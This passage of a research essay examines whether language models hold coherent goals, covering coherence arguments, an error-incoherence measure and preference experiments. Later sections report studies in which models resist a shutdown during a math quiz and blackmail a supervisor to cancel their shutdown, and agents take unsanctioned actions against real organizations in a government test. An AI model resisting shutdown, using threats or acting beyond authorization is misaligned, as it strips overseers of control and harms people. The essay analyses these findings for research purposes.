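The views differ on what happens when a user asks a model to act as a cautious banker, then tells it halfway through to become a gambler. On the instance view, one agent has changed its goals. On the instance-persona view, the gambler is a new agent and has no reason to look after the banker's savings. On the model-persona view, the banker in this conversation and the banker in someone else's are the same agent. An observer who accepts that view should expect the two bankers to make similar choices, but not necessarily to cooperate, since each may want only its own customer to do well.

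The interpretationist test of these views is which one predicts best, and the answer may differ for beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder found that different runs of the same model share many beliefs, while Mazeika and colleagues' politicians show that stated preferences can depend heavily on the role. We can still ascribe both beliefs and desires to the instance, and add that all instances of a model tend to share certain beliefs, much as people who went to the same school may know the same dates without having a common mind. This avoids ascribing the beliefs to the model and the desires to the persona, which would be awkward because interpretationists usually define belief and desire together, by how they jointly produce action.

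### Stable enough to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, and they think instability may be the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to them. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say that the model is pursuing one end by various means.

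They suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a separate agent. If a user asks a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Both tasks are hard and the model does them well, so beliefs and desires still help to explain what it does within each session. This amounts to treating the model as rational within a run.

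The second reply is that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. If this is correct, we can conclude much more about the model's instrumental goals, because a desire to please could give it reasons that carry over between sessions. The desire would also explain why the model writes poetry for one person and plays chess with another, but not why it picks whichever option comes first, unless users like that. Bennett's test applies too, so the model would have to please users in several unrelated ways before we could ascribe the desire to it.

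Agents built on language models have strengthened the case for stable dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide an objective into smaller goals, write and test code across several files, and try something else when a plan fails. A belief about the state of the code and a desire to do what the user asked would naturally explain this behavior. But they leave the question open and see three complications: users set the goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training, instructions and prompts may give an agent competing tendencies instead of an orderly set of desires.

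The first complication doesn't matter much for prediction. An agent whose user told it to digitize books has as much use for computing time as one that came up with the idea itself. The complication does matter when the user withdraws the instruction and we want to know whether any of the goal remains. The lack of memory matters more, because it limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan.

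### Carrying a goal into the next run

Suppose a model working for the library has ten spare hours of computing time. Using them now would digitize 1,000 pages. Saving them for a larger batch in a later run would digitize 1,500, if that run is also for the library.

If the goal is to digitize as many pages as possible in this run, saving hours of computing time for after the run does not serve that goal, however useful they would be later. The model has a reason to get and use computing time now, but no reason to build up a store that outlasts the run.

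If the goal is for the library's books to end up digitized, pages in later runs count too. The model should then save the hours if

$1500q > 1000$

where $q$ is the probability that the later run will work for the library. This requires $q$ to be above two thirds. If the library, the drug company and the chess club are equally likely to be the next customer, $q$ is one third and saving gives only 500 pages on average, so the model should use the hours at once. Even a goal that concerns the distant future gives little reason to accumulate resources for runs that will probably pursue something else.

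Memory can change this. If the model can leave a note that gets the later run to continue with the library's books 90 percent of the time, saving gives 1,350 pages on average and is the better choice. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents that already carry goals forward in this way. They live in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program keeps a memory stream for each agent, a file of what the agent observes, plans and concludes. Each day the program feeds the important entries back to a language model, GPT-3.5, which writes the next day's plan.

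One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into the plan. The model retained nothing from one request to the next, but the goal persisted because the program kept returning it to the context. Predictions of what such an agent will do over several days should therefore treat the model, its memory and the program that connects them as one system.

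An agent about to finish a run could also continue pursuing its goal by starting another copy with the same instructions, or many copies could work at once and put what they acquire into a common account. This leads to accumulation for a single goal only if the copies share that goal. Two copies that both want the library's whole collection digitized have reason to pool their computing time, but two that each want to finish their own shelf have reason to compete for it.

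Neither memory nor copying guarantees that the goal will persist. A later run might ignore the note, or read it and then drift from the goal. A program can also store facts without storing goals. The next run can then find the computing time but might use it for chess.

### Predictions that each kind supports

The kinds of local rationality support different instrumental predictions, even if we assume that the goal favors the means and that no competing aim is stronger. They can also combine. For example, a model might be rational about computing time in every run where it plays the library's assistant. That supports a broader prediction than rationality in a single run.

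| Rationality holds in | Seeking resources | Staying in operation | Protecting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | If the domain includes choices about getting them | If the domain includes threats to the system's operation | If the domain includes changes to the system's goals |
| One run | Those it can use before the run ends; a lasting store only if memory or copies carry the goal over | Until the task is finished | Against changes during the run; against later ones only if the goal concerns what happens then |
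| One role | Those the role's goals call for, each time the model plays it | If the role's goals still need the model's work | If the role's goals depend on the model playing it again |
| Each of several orderings | Those that all the orderings favor; otherwise only as often as the model uses one that does | The same | Only if one ordering stays in use long enough to carry out the plan |

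## Whether more capable models become more coherent

A model that is rational only within a run or a role may have successors that are rational across runs and roles. If so, its inconsistencies are a poor guide to the systems that arguments about AI risk describe. Several writers expect models to become more coherent in this way, though they disagree about what would cause the change and how strong that cause would be.

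### Pressures toward coherence

Omohundro thought that competition would partly correct an agent's inconsistencies, because anyone who can profit from them has a reason to look for them. Irrational traders lose money to sharper ones, and natural selection acts against animals whose mistakes their competitors exploit. But markets and evolution only act against flaws that somebody already exploits. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove even the flaws that nobody exploits, unless the repairs took too many resources. He also thought that a system is often irrational as a whole because two or more of its rational parts conflict. If he is right, a model that mixes several coherent rankings would only have to settle on one to become coherent.

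Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim against Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function. She replies that coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely without ruling any out, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences that actually produce its behavior, not on whether an observer can make sense of that behavior.

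In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. If it only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently at each step, it has wasted money by its own standards and so has a reason to change. An observer could also explain its choices by saying that it wanted exactly this sequence.

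Grace describes three ways such reasons could make AI systems more coherent. A system might reform itself, its makers might prefer or select more coherent systems, or coherent systems might outcompete the rest. The makers' choice doesn't require the system to notice anything. For example, if an owner thinks a red ball is worth at most $13, and his assistant pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to fix the assistant.

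She also guesses that more coherent systems will usually look more goal-directed. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting a peculiar sequence of red and blue balls, though that would also be coherent. With a fixed price, it wastes less and so gets more of what it wants.

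Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can make a model more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting events correctly. The model's forecasts also contradicted one another less, although nobody had rewarded consistency. This makes sense, because contradictory forecasts can't all be right. The study is weaker evidence that training makes preferences more coherent, since no later event shows whether a model should have preferred tea to coffee.

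### What an incoherent agent should change

It is less obvious how an incoherent agent would repair itself. The agent that lost three pence by swapping fruit in a circle could see the loss as a reason to reform, but it could also conclude that the loss was a good deal, because it preferred each swap to keeping its penny.

Inconsistent prices cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By its own standards $1 is then as good as $2, so losing a dollar gives it no reason to change. The inconsistency also affects other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at the second price and two apples at the first. Grace says it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

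People who discover that they have been paying two prices for the same kind of apple usually fix the inconsistency and go on valuing money, because their many other settled preferences about money outweigh the odd one. An agent whose inconsistency is limited can probably repair it in the same way. The objection is more serious if the agent has two conflicting rankings of about equal weight, because the agent then has no better reason to revise one than the other. In that case, we can't predict from its preferences what it will want after the repair. A developer who trains the model can avoid this problem by judging the model against an outside standard.

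AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to become more coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. A language model in ordinary use does not meet the last condition, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers. It may not meet the first either, since it often gives its conflicting answers in separate conversations. The pressure on such a model to become coherent therefore has to come mainly from developers and competition.

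AI Impacts concedes that this pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases, and Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. She adds that this is an uncertain guide to AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

Even strong pressure toward coherence needn't produce an expected utility maximizer, also called a VNM-agent after von Neumann and Morgenstern. The online essay *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up* suggests that there may be several stable forms a mind can take. It tentatively offers the example of an economy, which can become more productive without having a fixed utility function.

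An economy can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose that half of a town's money belongs to people who fear a flood. If a flood seems likely, they spend heavily on sandbags, which leaves them with less influence over what the town does if the weather stays dry. The town's choices in dry weather therefore depend on how likely a flood seemed beforehand. The essay doesn't explain how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders, so it is unclear how stable this alternative is. One commenter pointed out that an agent that cares only about the distant future will, other things equal, affect it more than one that also cares about following norms.

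### Measuring how models fail

These arguments do not settle whether more capable models are more coherent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of inconsistency, how much a model's errors vary across repeated attempts at the same task. The title comes from a 2023 essay by one of the group, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess".

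Sohl-Dickstein had supported this with a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

These rankings are the opinions of only 11 people, and the question about coherence combined several things, including how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed utility function and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat fits a simple goal because it does so little. A large company has more complicated goals, but this doesn't mean it works against itself.

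The 2026 paper uses a standard way of dividing error into two parts:

$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its separate answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, added up over all the questions $i$:

$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$

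Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A simple version of the measure treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and adds up the squared differences from the truth. A model certain of A has an error of 0, while one certain of B has an error of 2, because it is wrong by 1 about both A and B. The table shows three models that each answer the question ten times.

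| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A five times, B five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The second model's average answer gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so its squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each answer is equally far from that average, so the variance is also 0.5. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a related measure based on logarithms of the probabilities. Hägele and colleagues report that the different versions of the measure gave similar results.

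The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The frontier models all date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much more capable models released since.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, tried to fix problems in real software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They attempted each question or task at least 30 times. For the software problems, the measure compared attempts by which tests they passed.

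### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, but the size of the increase varied. On the software tasks, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence at first but the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the safety questions, they no longer had a right answer from which to measure bias, but the content of the answers still varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one extreme case, chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

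The effect of model size on coherence varied with question difficulty and model family. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not.

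Bias and variance can both fall while error-incoherence rises. Suppose moving to a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3. Total error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the share due to variance rises from 40 to 60 percent. On the hardest questions, Qwen's bias fell faster than its variance as model size increased.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Each trained model then had to continue from its own previous steps. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

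That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but it doesn't show that larger language models acquire the right goals first. The smaller models missed the target because they were bad at imitating the program, which isn't the same as being good at pursuing a different target. The variance also came only from different starting points, not from repeated attempts, because the models always chose their most probable next output.

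Two methods of correcting errors reduced error-incoherence. A larger reasoning budget reduced it slightly on the science questions, except for Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If we average ten independent answers from the last model in the table, variance falls from 0.18 to 0.018 while squared bias stays at 0.02, so error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to about 0.47. Averaging is easy with exam questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

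Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the measure

Many critics thought this inference went too far, and the table shows one reason. In its three rows, error-incoherence equals the proportion of right answers, so the most accurate model has the highest score. (Over many questions the two can differ, because a model that is right about 98 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to two others has an error-incoherence of zero.) A very capable system could make almost no errors and still have a score near 1. Hägele and colleagues say plainly that a lower error rate can go with higher error-incoherence, but readers can easily forget this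 when they read that larger models are "more incoherent".

A system can also have a low score without pursuing a goal. A broken program that always answers B has no variance, so all its errors count as coherent. The same is true of a model that has learned a false fact about chemistry and repeats it every time. Bias therefore isn't good evidence of a misaligned goal unless the same goal also explains errors on other tasks.

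The measure also covers only errors, which is a problem for predicting instrumental goals. If an agent told to digitize every book obtains extra computing time and then digitizes them all, it has done its task perfectly. Obtaining the computing time affects neither the bias nor the variance unless the researchers count it as an error.

Models also reason for longer about questions they find hard, so comparing different questions can't show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues tried to address this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found that the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

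This is the best evidence in the paper that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but other explanations remain. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can support nearly any of them. A model may also reason for longer in runs where it is already unsure. Researchers could test this last possibility by stopping some runs early at random and comparing the answers.

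Variance also combines failures with different causes. Suppose the library tells its agent not to scan fragile books, and the agent damages one. It may have lost track of the instruction after thousands of pages, never checked whether the book was fragile, or known that it was fragile and put speed first. All three could happen in some runs and not others, but only the third suggests a competing goal. One critic proposed testing for the first by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for the second by offering the agent a chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist through both are more likely to come from what the agent values.

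Hägele and colleagues accept some of these limits. Their method needs a right answer, so it is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They also distinguish two sources of bias. A model may consistently depart from the objective it was trained on, or developers may have trained it on the wrong objective. Their tasks had clear objectives, so the experiments hardly tested the second source. They worry that this source would dominate as models improve, because a model that reliably pursues a badly chosen objective will have little variance and a lot of bias.

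The results are some evidence that models from 2025 often failed at hard tasks without pursuing a stable alternative goal. They are much weaker evidence about a system that rarely fails, or about one that succeeds at something its developers shouldn't have asked for.

### Better preferences and messier errors

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in the preferences of larger models, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single belief better predicted the answers of more capable models. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures the consistency of errors rather than the coherence of preferences, so it doesn't conflict with either result.

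A larger model can have more coherent preferences than a smaller one but less coherent errors. Suppose a customer likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, and two models choose drinks for him. The smaller model always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. Its choices form a cycle, but its error-incoherence is zero because it makes the same mistake every time. The larger model makes the right choice 95 percent of the time for each pair and errs at random the rest of the time. Its usual choices form a single ranking, and its average error is much lower, at 0.1 instead of about 0.67. But its error-incoherence is 0.95 because all of its mistakes are occasional slips.

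If training instead teaches a model to pick whichever option comes first, it will give the same answer each time someone repeats a question with the options in the same order. Its errors will be perfectly consistent, but its choices will no longer reveal a ranking of the drinks.

This may also help to explain two findings about reasoning that seem to conflict. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models broke the axioms of expected utility less often when they used more reasoning. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent where reasoning was longer. The studies measured different things and compared different kinds of longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found the strongest effect in runs that happened to be long, whereas giving models a larger reasoning budget usually made their errors slightly more consistent.

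The coherence of a system's preferences is evidence of whether it has a stable goal, and the variation in its errors is evidence of how reliably it will carry out a plan. A model's preferences could become more coherent without the model becoming reliable enough to carry out a long plan. It is also too early to say that preferences have become coherent in general. Andrews cites a 2026 stress test by Ajayi and colleagues in which substantial incoherence remained, and he considers the strength of the earlier finding contested.

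### Training for coherence directly

Developers could train models to be coherent instead of waiting for coherence to emerge. Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's answers depart from the axioms and penalizing those departures during training. His proposal relies on theorems showing that a finite set of choices or probabilities satisfies certain conditions if and only if some set of beliefs or preferences could rationally produce it. Developers can check these conditions using only the model's answers, without knowing which answers are correct.

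For beliefs, the penalty is the largest sure profit per dollar staked that someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. By these probabilities, a bet that pays 50 cents if it rains is worth 30 cents, and so is a bet that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. A trader can sell the model both bets for 60 cents and pay out exactly 50. The total stake is one dollar, so the penalty is 0.1. If the model lowers its probability of no rain to 0.4, the penalty disappears.

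In the test of preferences, the model repeatedly divides a budget among goods at different prices. Suppose it spends $10 on one basket when a second would have cost $9. At other prices, it spends $10 on the second basket when the first would have cost $9. Each choice suggests that it prefers the basket it bought, since it could have had the other and kept a dollar. Andrews suggests measuring how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here the answer is 10 percent, so the penalty is again 0.1. A third test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

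Andrews also proposes describing the same choice in several ways and penalizing the model if its answers conflict. This would discourage framing effects and might also reduce the effect of option order. But he reports no training runs of his own, so it isn't known how well the penalties would work or whether any improvement would extend to choices very unlike those in training.

The proposal would not remove every kind of inconsistency. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions and testing its consistency within that role. A model could avoid all penalties and still choose differently as a cautious banker than as a reckless gambler. Andrews also stresses that a model that is coherent everywhere could have terrible goals, since a consistent desire for more computing time would avoid the penalties just as well as a consistent desire for less.

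## Whether inconsistent models pursue instrumental goals

To predict that a model will seek resources or resist shutdown, we need evidence that its preferences affect what it does as well as how it answers questions.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such evidence by offering models a prize. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes included government policies and rescues, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. The utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

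The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. In each prompt, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that its work was for a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. They compared pieces whose prompts differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models that weren't told about the prize decided which piece was better.

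A model that works harder for what it prefers should do better work for outcomes near the top of its ranking. Across 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, that work won only 51.2 percent of the time, which is about what chance would produce. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome as the prize, or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
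| An added instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome as the prize, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better, and the judges could tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman also found no sign that a bigger gap in utility between the two prizes had a bigger effect, and letting the models reason before they wrote an essay didn't help.

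This is good evidence that a model doesn't try harder to bring about whatever it picks in a questionnaire, but the reason is less clear. The model may have no desire for the outcome, or it may doubt, as most people would, that a good essay will save 60 pandas. The models did worse work when the prize was harmful, which suggests that they paid some attention to it, but training to avoid harmful requests could have this effect whether or not a model believed the prize was real.

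The experiment also measures only how well a model does assigned work. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. Preferences may therefore influence what a model chooses to do more than how hard it works at it. That choice usually matters more for predicting instrumental goals. The library's system, for example, could ask for more computing time without scanning books any better than usual.

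### Having to do the chosen task

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each model do the task it chose instead of promising it a prize that wasn't believable. Twenty models chose between two lengths of the same task, two questions to answer, or two pieces of professional work, and then started on the one they had picked. In the professional tasks, the researchers cut each answer off after 300 tokens, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

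In the first experiment, the longer version always had twice as many items as the shorter one. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order or converting temperatures, while others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the two kinds of task required the same amount of writing, so they were not just avoiding length. This aversion to tedium tended to be stronger in more capable models, although among models that didn't reason before answering, the trend could have been due to chance.

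Given a choice of questions, nearly every model tended to pick those whose answers resembled what models write when they can write about anything. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome; other things equal, a model would pick such a question only about one time in seven.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. The same trend appeared for professional tasks, but it mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favored one position in the list. They prefer to include those models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause.

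Each model had to do the task it chose, so these preferences predict something it does. They don't show that it would do anything else to get the task it prefers. A model might, without pursuing any goal, pick the question it could answer most easily, and Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

Researchers could combine the two designs by telling a model that its next job will be writing metaphors if its essay wins and sorting words if it loses, and then keeping the promise. The prize would be believable, and the model would have to earn it by writing rather than simply choose it. If the model wrote better essays under these conditions, that would be good evidence that its aversion to tedium motivates it.

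Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time, with tools for running programs and reading the web. More capable models did more with it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These activities are only slight evidence against a general tendency to gather resources, since a session lasted at most ten turns and a model without a task has little use for resources.

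### Points now or points later

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models avoid shutdown and similar threats for instrumental reasons. In the game it used, a model with the goal of maximizing its points picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion, less computing power or human oversight. The prompt rates this penalty from 0 (none) to 10. One version has no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at each rating.

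The researchers found no trade-off between points and the consequence in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, a weak one in 17 and a clear one in five. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the third point to avoid any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up only once the chance reached about 50 percent.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, but their classification is strict. When the threat was shutdown, Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice whatever the rating. They classify this as no trade-off, although a model that cared only about points would also behave this way. A trade-off counted as clear only if the model's choices shifted in the same direction, or not at all, at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 answers at each rating, random variation alone can break this pattern. If a model has a 95 percent chance of picking 3 at two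 neighboring ratings, the share of answers picking 3 will move the wrong way about 40 percent of the time.

Their instrumental hypothesis was that a model avoids deletion in order to go on earning points. Suppose that $n$ more rounds are still to come, each worth three points, and that picking 3 now brings a probability $d$ of deletion. Picking 3 is then worth $3 + 3n(1-d)$ on average, and picking 2 is worth $2 + 3n$. Picking 3 is better only if

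$d < \frac{1}{3n}$

The model should accept any risk of deletion below one third if one round is still to come, but only a risk below one thirtieth if ten are. If no rounds remain, it should pick 3 however likely deletion is.

To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues added to the prompt that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, as predicted, but more averse to human oversight, which had never threatened its points.

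Only GPT-5's results gave the hypothesis some support, because the rating for lost capabilities no longer had a statistically significant effect on its choices. Even this support is doubtful, because the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16. The researchers collected 10 answers per rating instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance.

The results are fairly good evidence that these models didn't avoid deletion to earn points in later rounds. They don't rule out other instrumental reasons, since a model might expect deletion to stop it from helping users after the game. They also don't show that the models want to survive, because no real deletion was going to happen and a model may have learned from stories and its training that AIs avoid deletion. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model an important job to do after the game.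 If it avoids deletion so that it can do the job, its aversion should grow with the job's importance and disappear if another system can do the job.

### Shutdown in the middle of a quiz

The best-known experiments on self-preservation give a model a task to finish. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they were given no instructions about shutdown.

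These rates depended heavily on wording. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 percent when the user explained that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 percent when the user added that this instruction took priority over every other.

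A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model's instructions were to allow shutdown even if it hadn't finished. It resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23 percent in Palisade's larger sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, it didn't resist in any of 100 runs. According to BlueDot, models in Palisade's results resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the general instructions for the session than when it was in the user's message.

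An interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, the team found that three leading models stopped resisting once told how to comply, and still didn't resist when told that a more capable system would replace them. The team also asked models to shut down after they had submitted their answers, and all of them complied.

Several explanations fit a model that resists shutdown in the middle of the quiz. They differ over when it should stop resisting.

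| Explanation of the resistance | When it should end |
|---|---|
| The model wants to keep running for its own sake | Only when shutdown serves something it wants more |
| It wants to finish the quiz, which shutdown would prevent | When the quiz is finished, or another machine will finish it |
| It can't tell which instruction comes first | When somebody makes the order clear |
| Training has given it a habit of working on whatever is unfinished | When the quiz is finished, but not when another machine will finish it |
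| It thinks that getting around the shutdown is part of the puzzle | When it has good reason to think that the shutdown is real |

The models' willingness to shut down after the quiz counts against a strong desire to keep running. It fits the other four explanations about equally well. To distinguish a goal of finishing from a habit of persisting, researchers could promise the models that another machine will take over the remaining problems. To test whether the models are treating the shutdown as a puzzle, researchers could stage it during ordinary work, where it looks less like a trick.

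The effect of clearer instructions doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning instrumentally, though people often take it to. A model that stays on to finish a quiz has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot, and that reason comes from the user's request. The instruction to allow shutdown gives the model a competing aim, which it follows when the user makes that aim strong enough. The effect is therefore evidence against a desire for survival that overrides what users say, but not against a weaker instrumental reason to avoid shutdown.

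Ambiguous instructions also explain GPT-5's behavior better than Grok 4's. The instruction to allow shutdown even if the task can't be finished is fairly clear, and Grok 4 violated it two-thirds of the time. An even stronger instruction didn't obviously clarify anything except how much the user cared.

Thorstad compares a request to shut down with telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, he would rather do that. A prediction based only on what the dog likes to eat would be wrong whenever he was told to drop his food. Similarly, someone who knows only that a model would do better by staying on can't predict what it will do when asked to shut down.

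He also notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which resistance did no real harm, and that most of the resistance that persisted when models were told to comply came from one model. He therefore thinks the results are weak evidence that future systems would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. In that situation, a request to stop would also be evidence that something was going badly wrong, which would give a system that cares about people another reason to comply. This argument is sensible for a system that cares about people and believes the warning, but the quiz doesn't test either condition.

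### Blackmail without an unfinished task

The model's behavior in another experiment is harder to attribute to an unfinished task. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. The emails implied that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

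The hypothesis that the model wanted to avoid shutdown explains this well, because the model had to combine two otherwise unrelated facts to find a means of doing so. The strongest competing explanation is that the model was role-playing. When an AI in a story learns of its own shutdown and of a useful secret, it is easy to guess what happens next, and language models are very good at continuing stories. One could test between these explanations by adding many other facts to the emails, along with some honest ways to argue for a delay. A model looking for a way to stay on should use whichever method looks most likely to work, whereas a model completing a familiar plot should choose blackmail even when an honest argument would clearly work better.

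Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also removed the model's assigned goal and told it that its replacement would have the same aims. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company, some distrusted what they had read about the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was important. Lynch and colleagues suspect a combination of motives. Models can therefore resist shutdown even without an unfinished task, but it is unclear how much they would resist if they thought the people involved were real.

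### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents in 10 of these runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A human reviewer stopped the most serious one, which targeted a real software project. AISI said it had found no resulting harm. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases on the same day as AISI.

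The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do without them. The rate therefore isn't an estimate of how often these models would behave this way in ordinary use.

The models also differed a great deal. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* puts the rate for Mythos 5 at about 21 percent. If that is right, the other six models together acted without authorization in only one of 79 runs.

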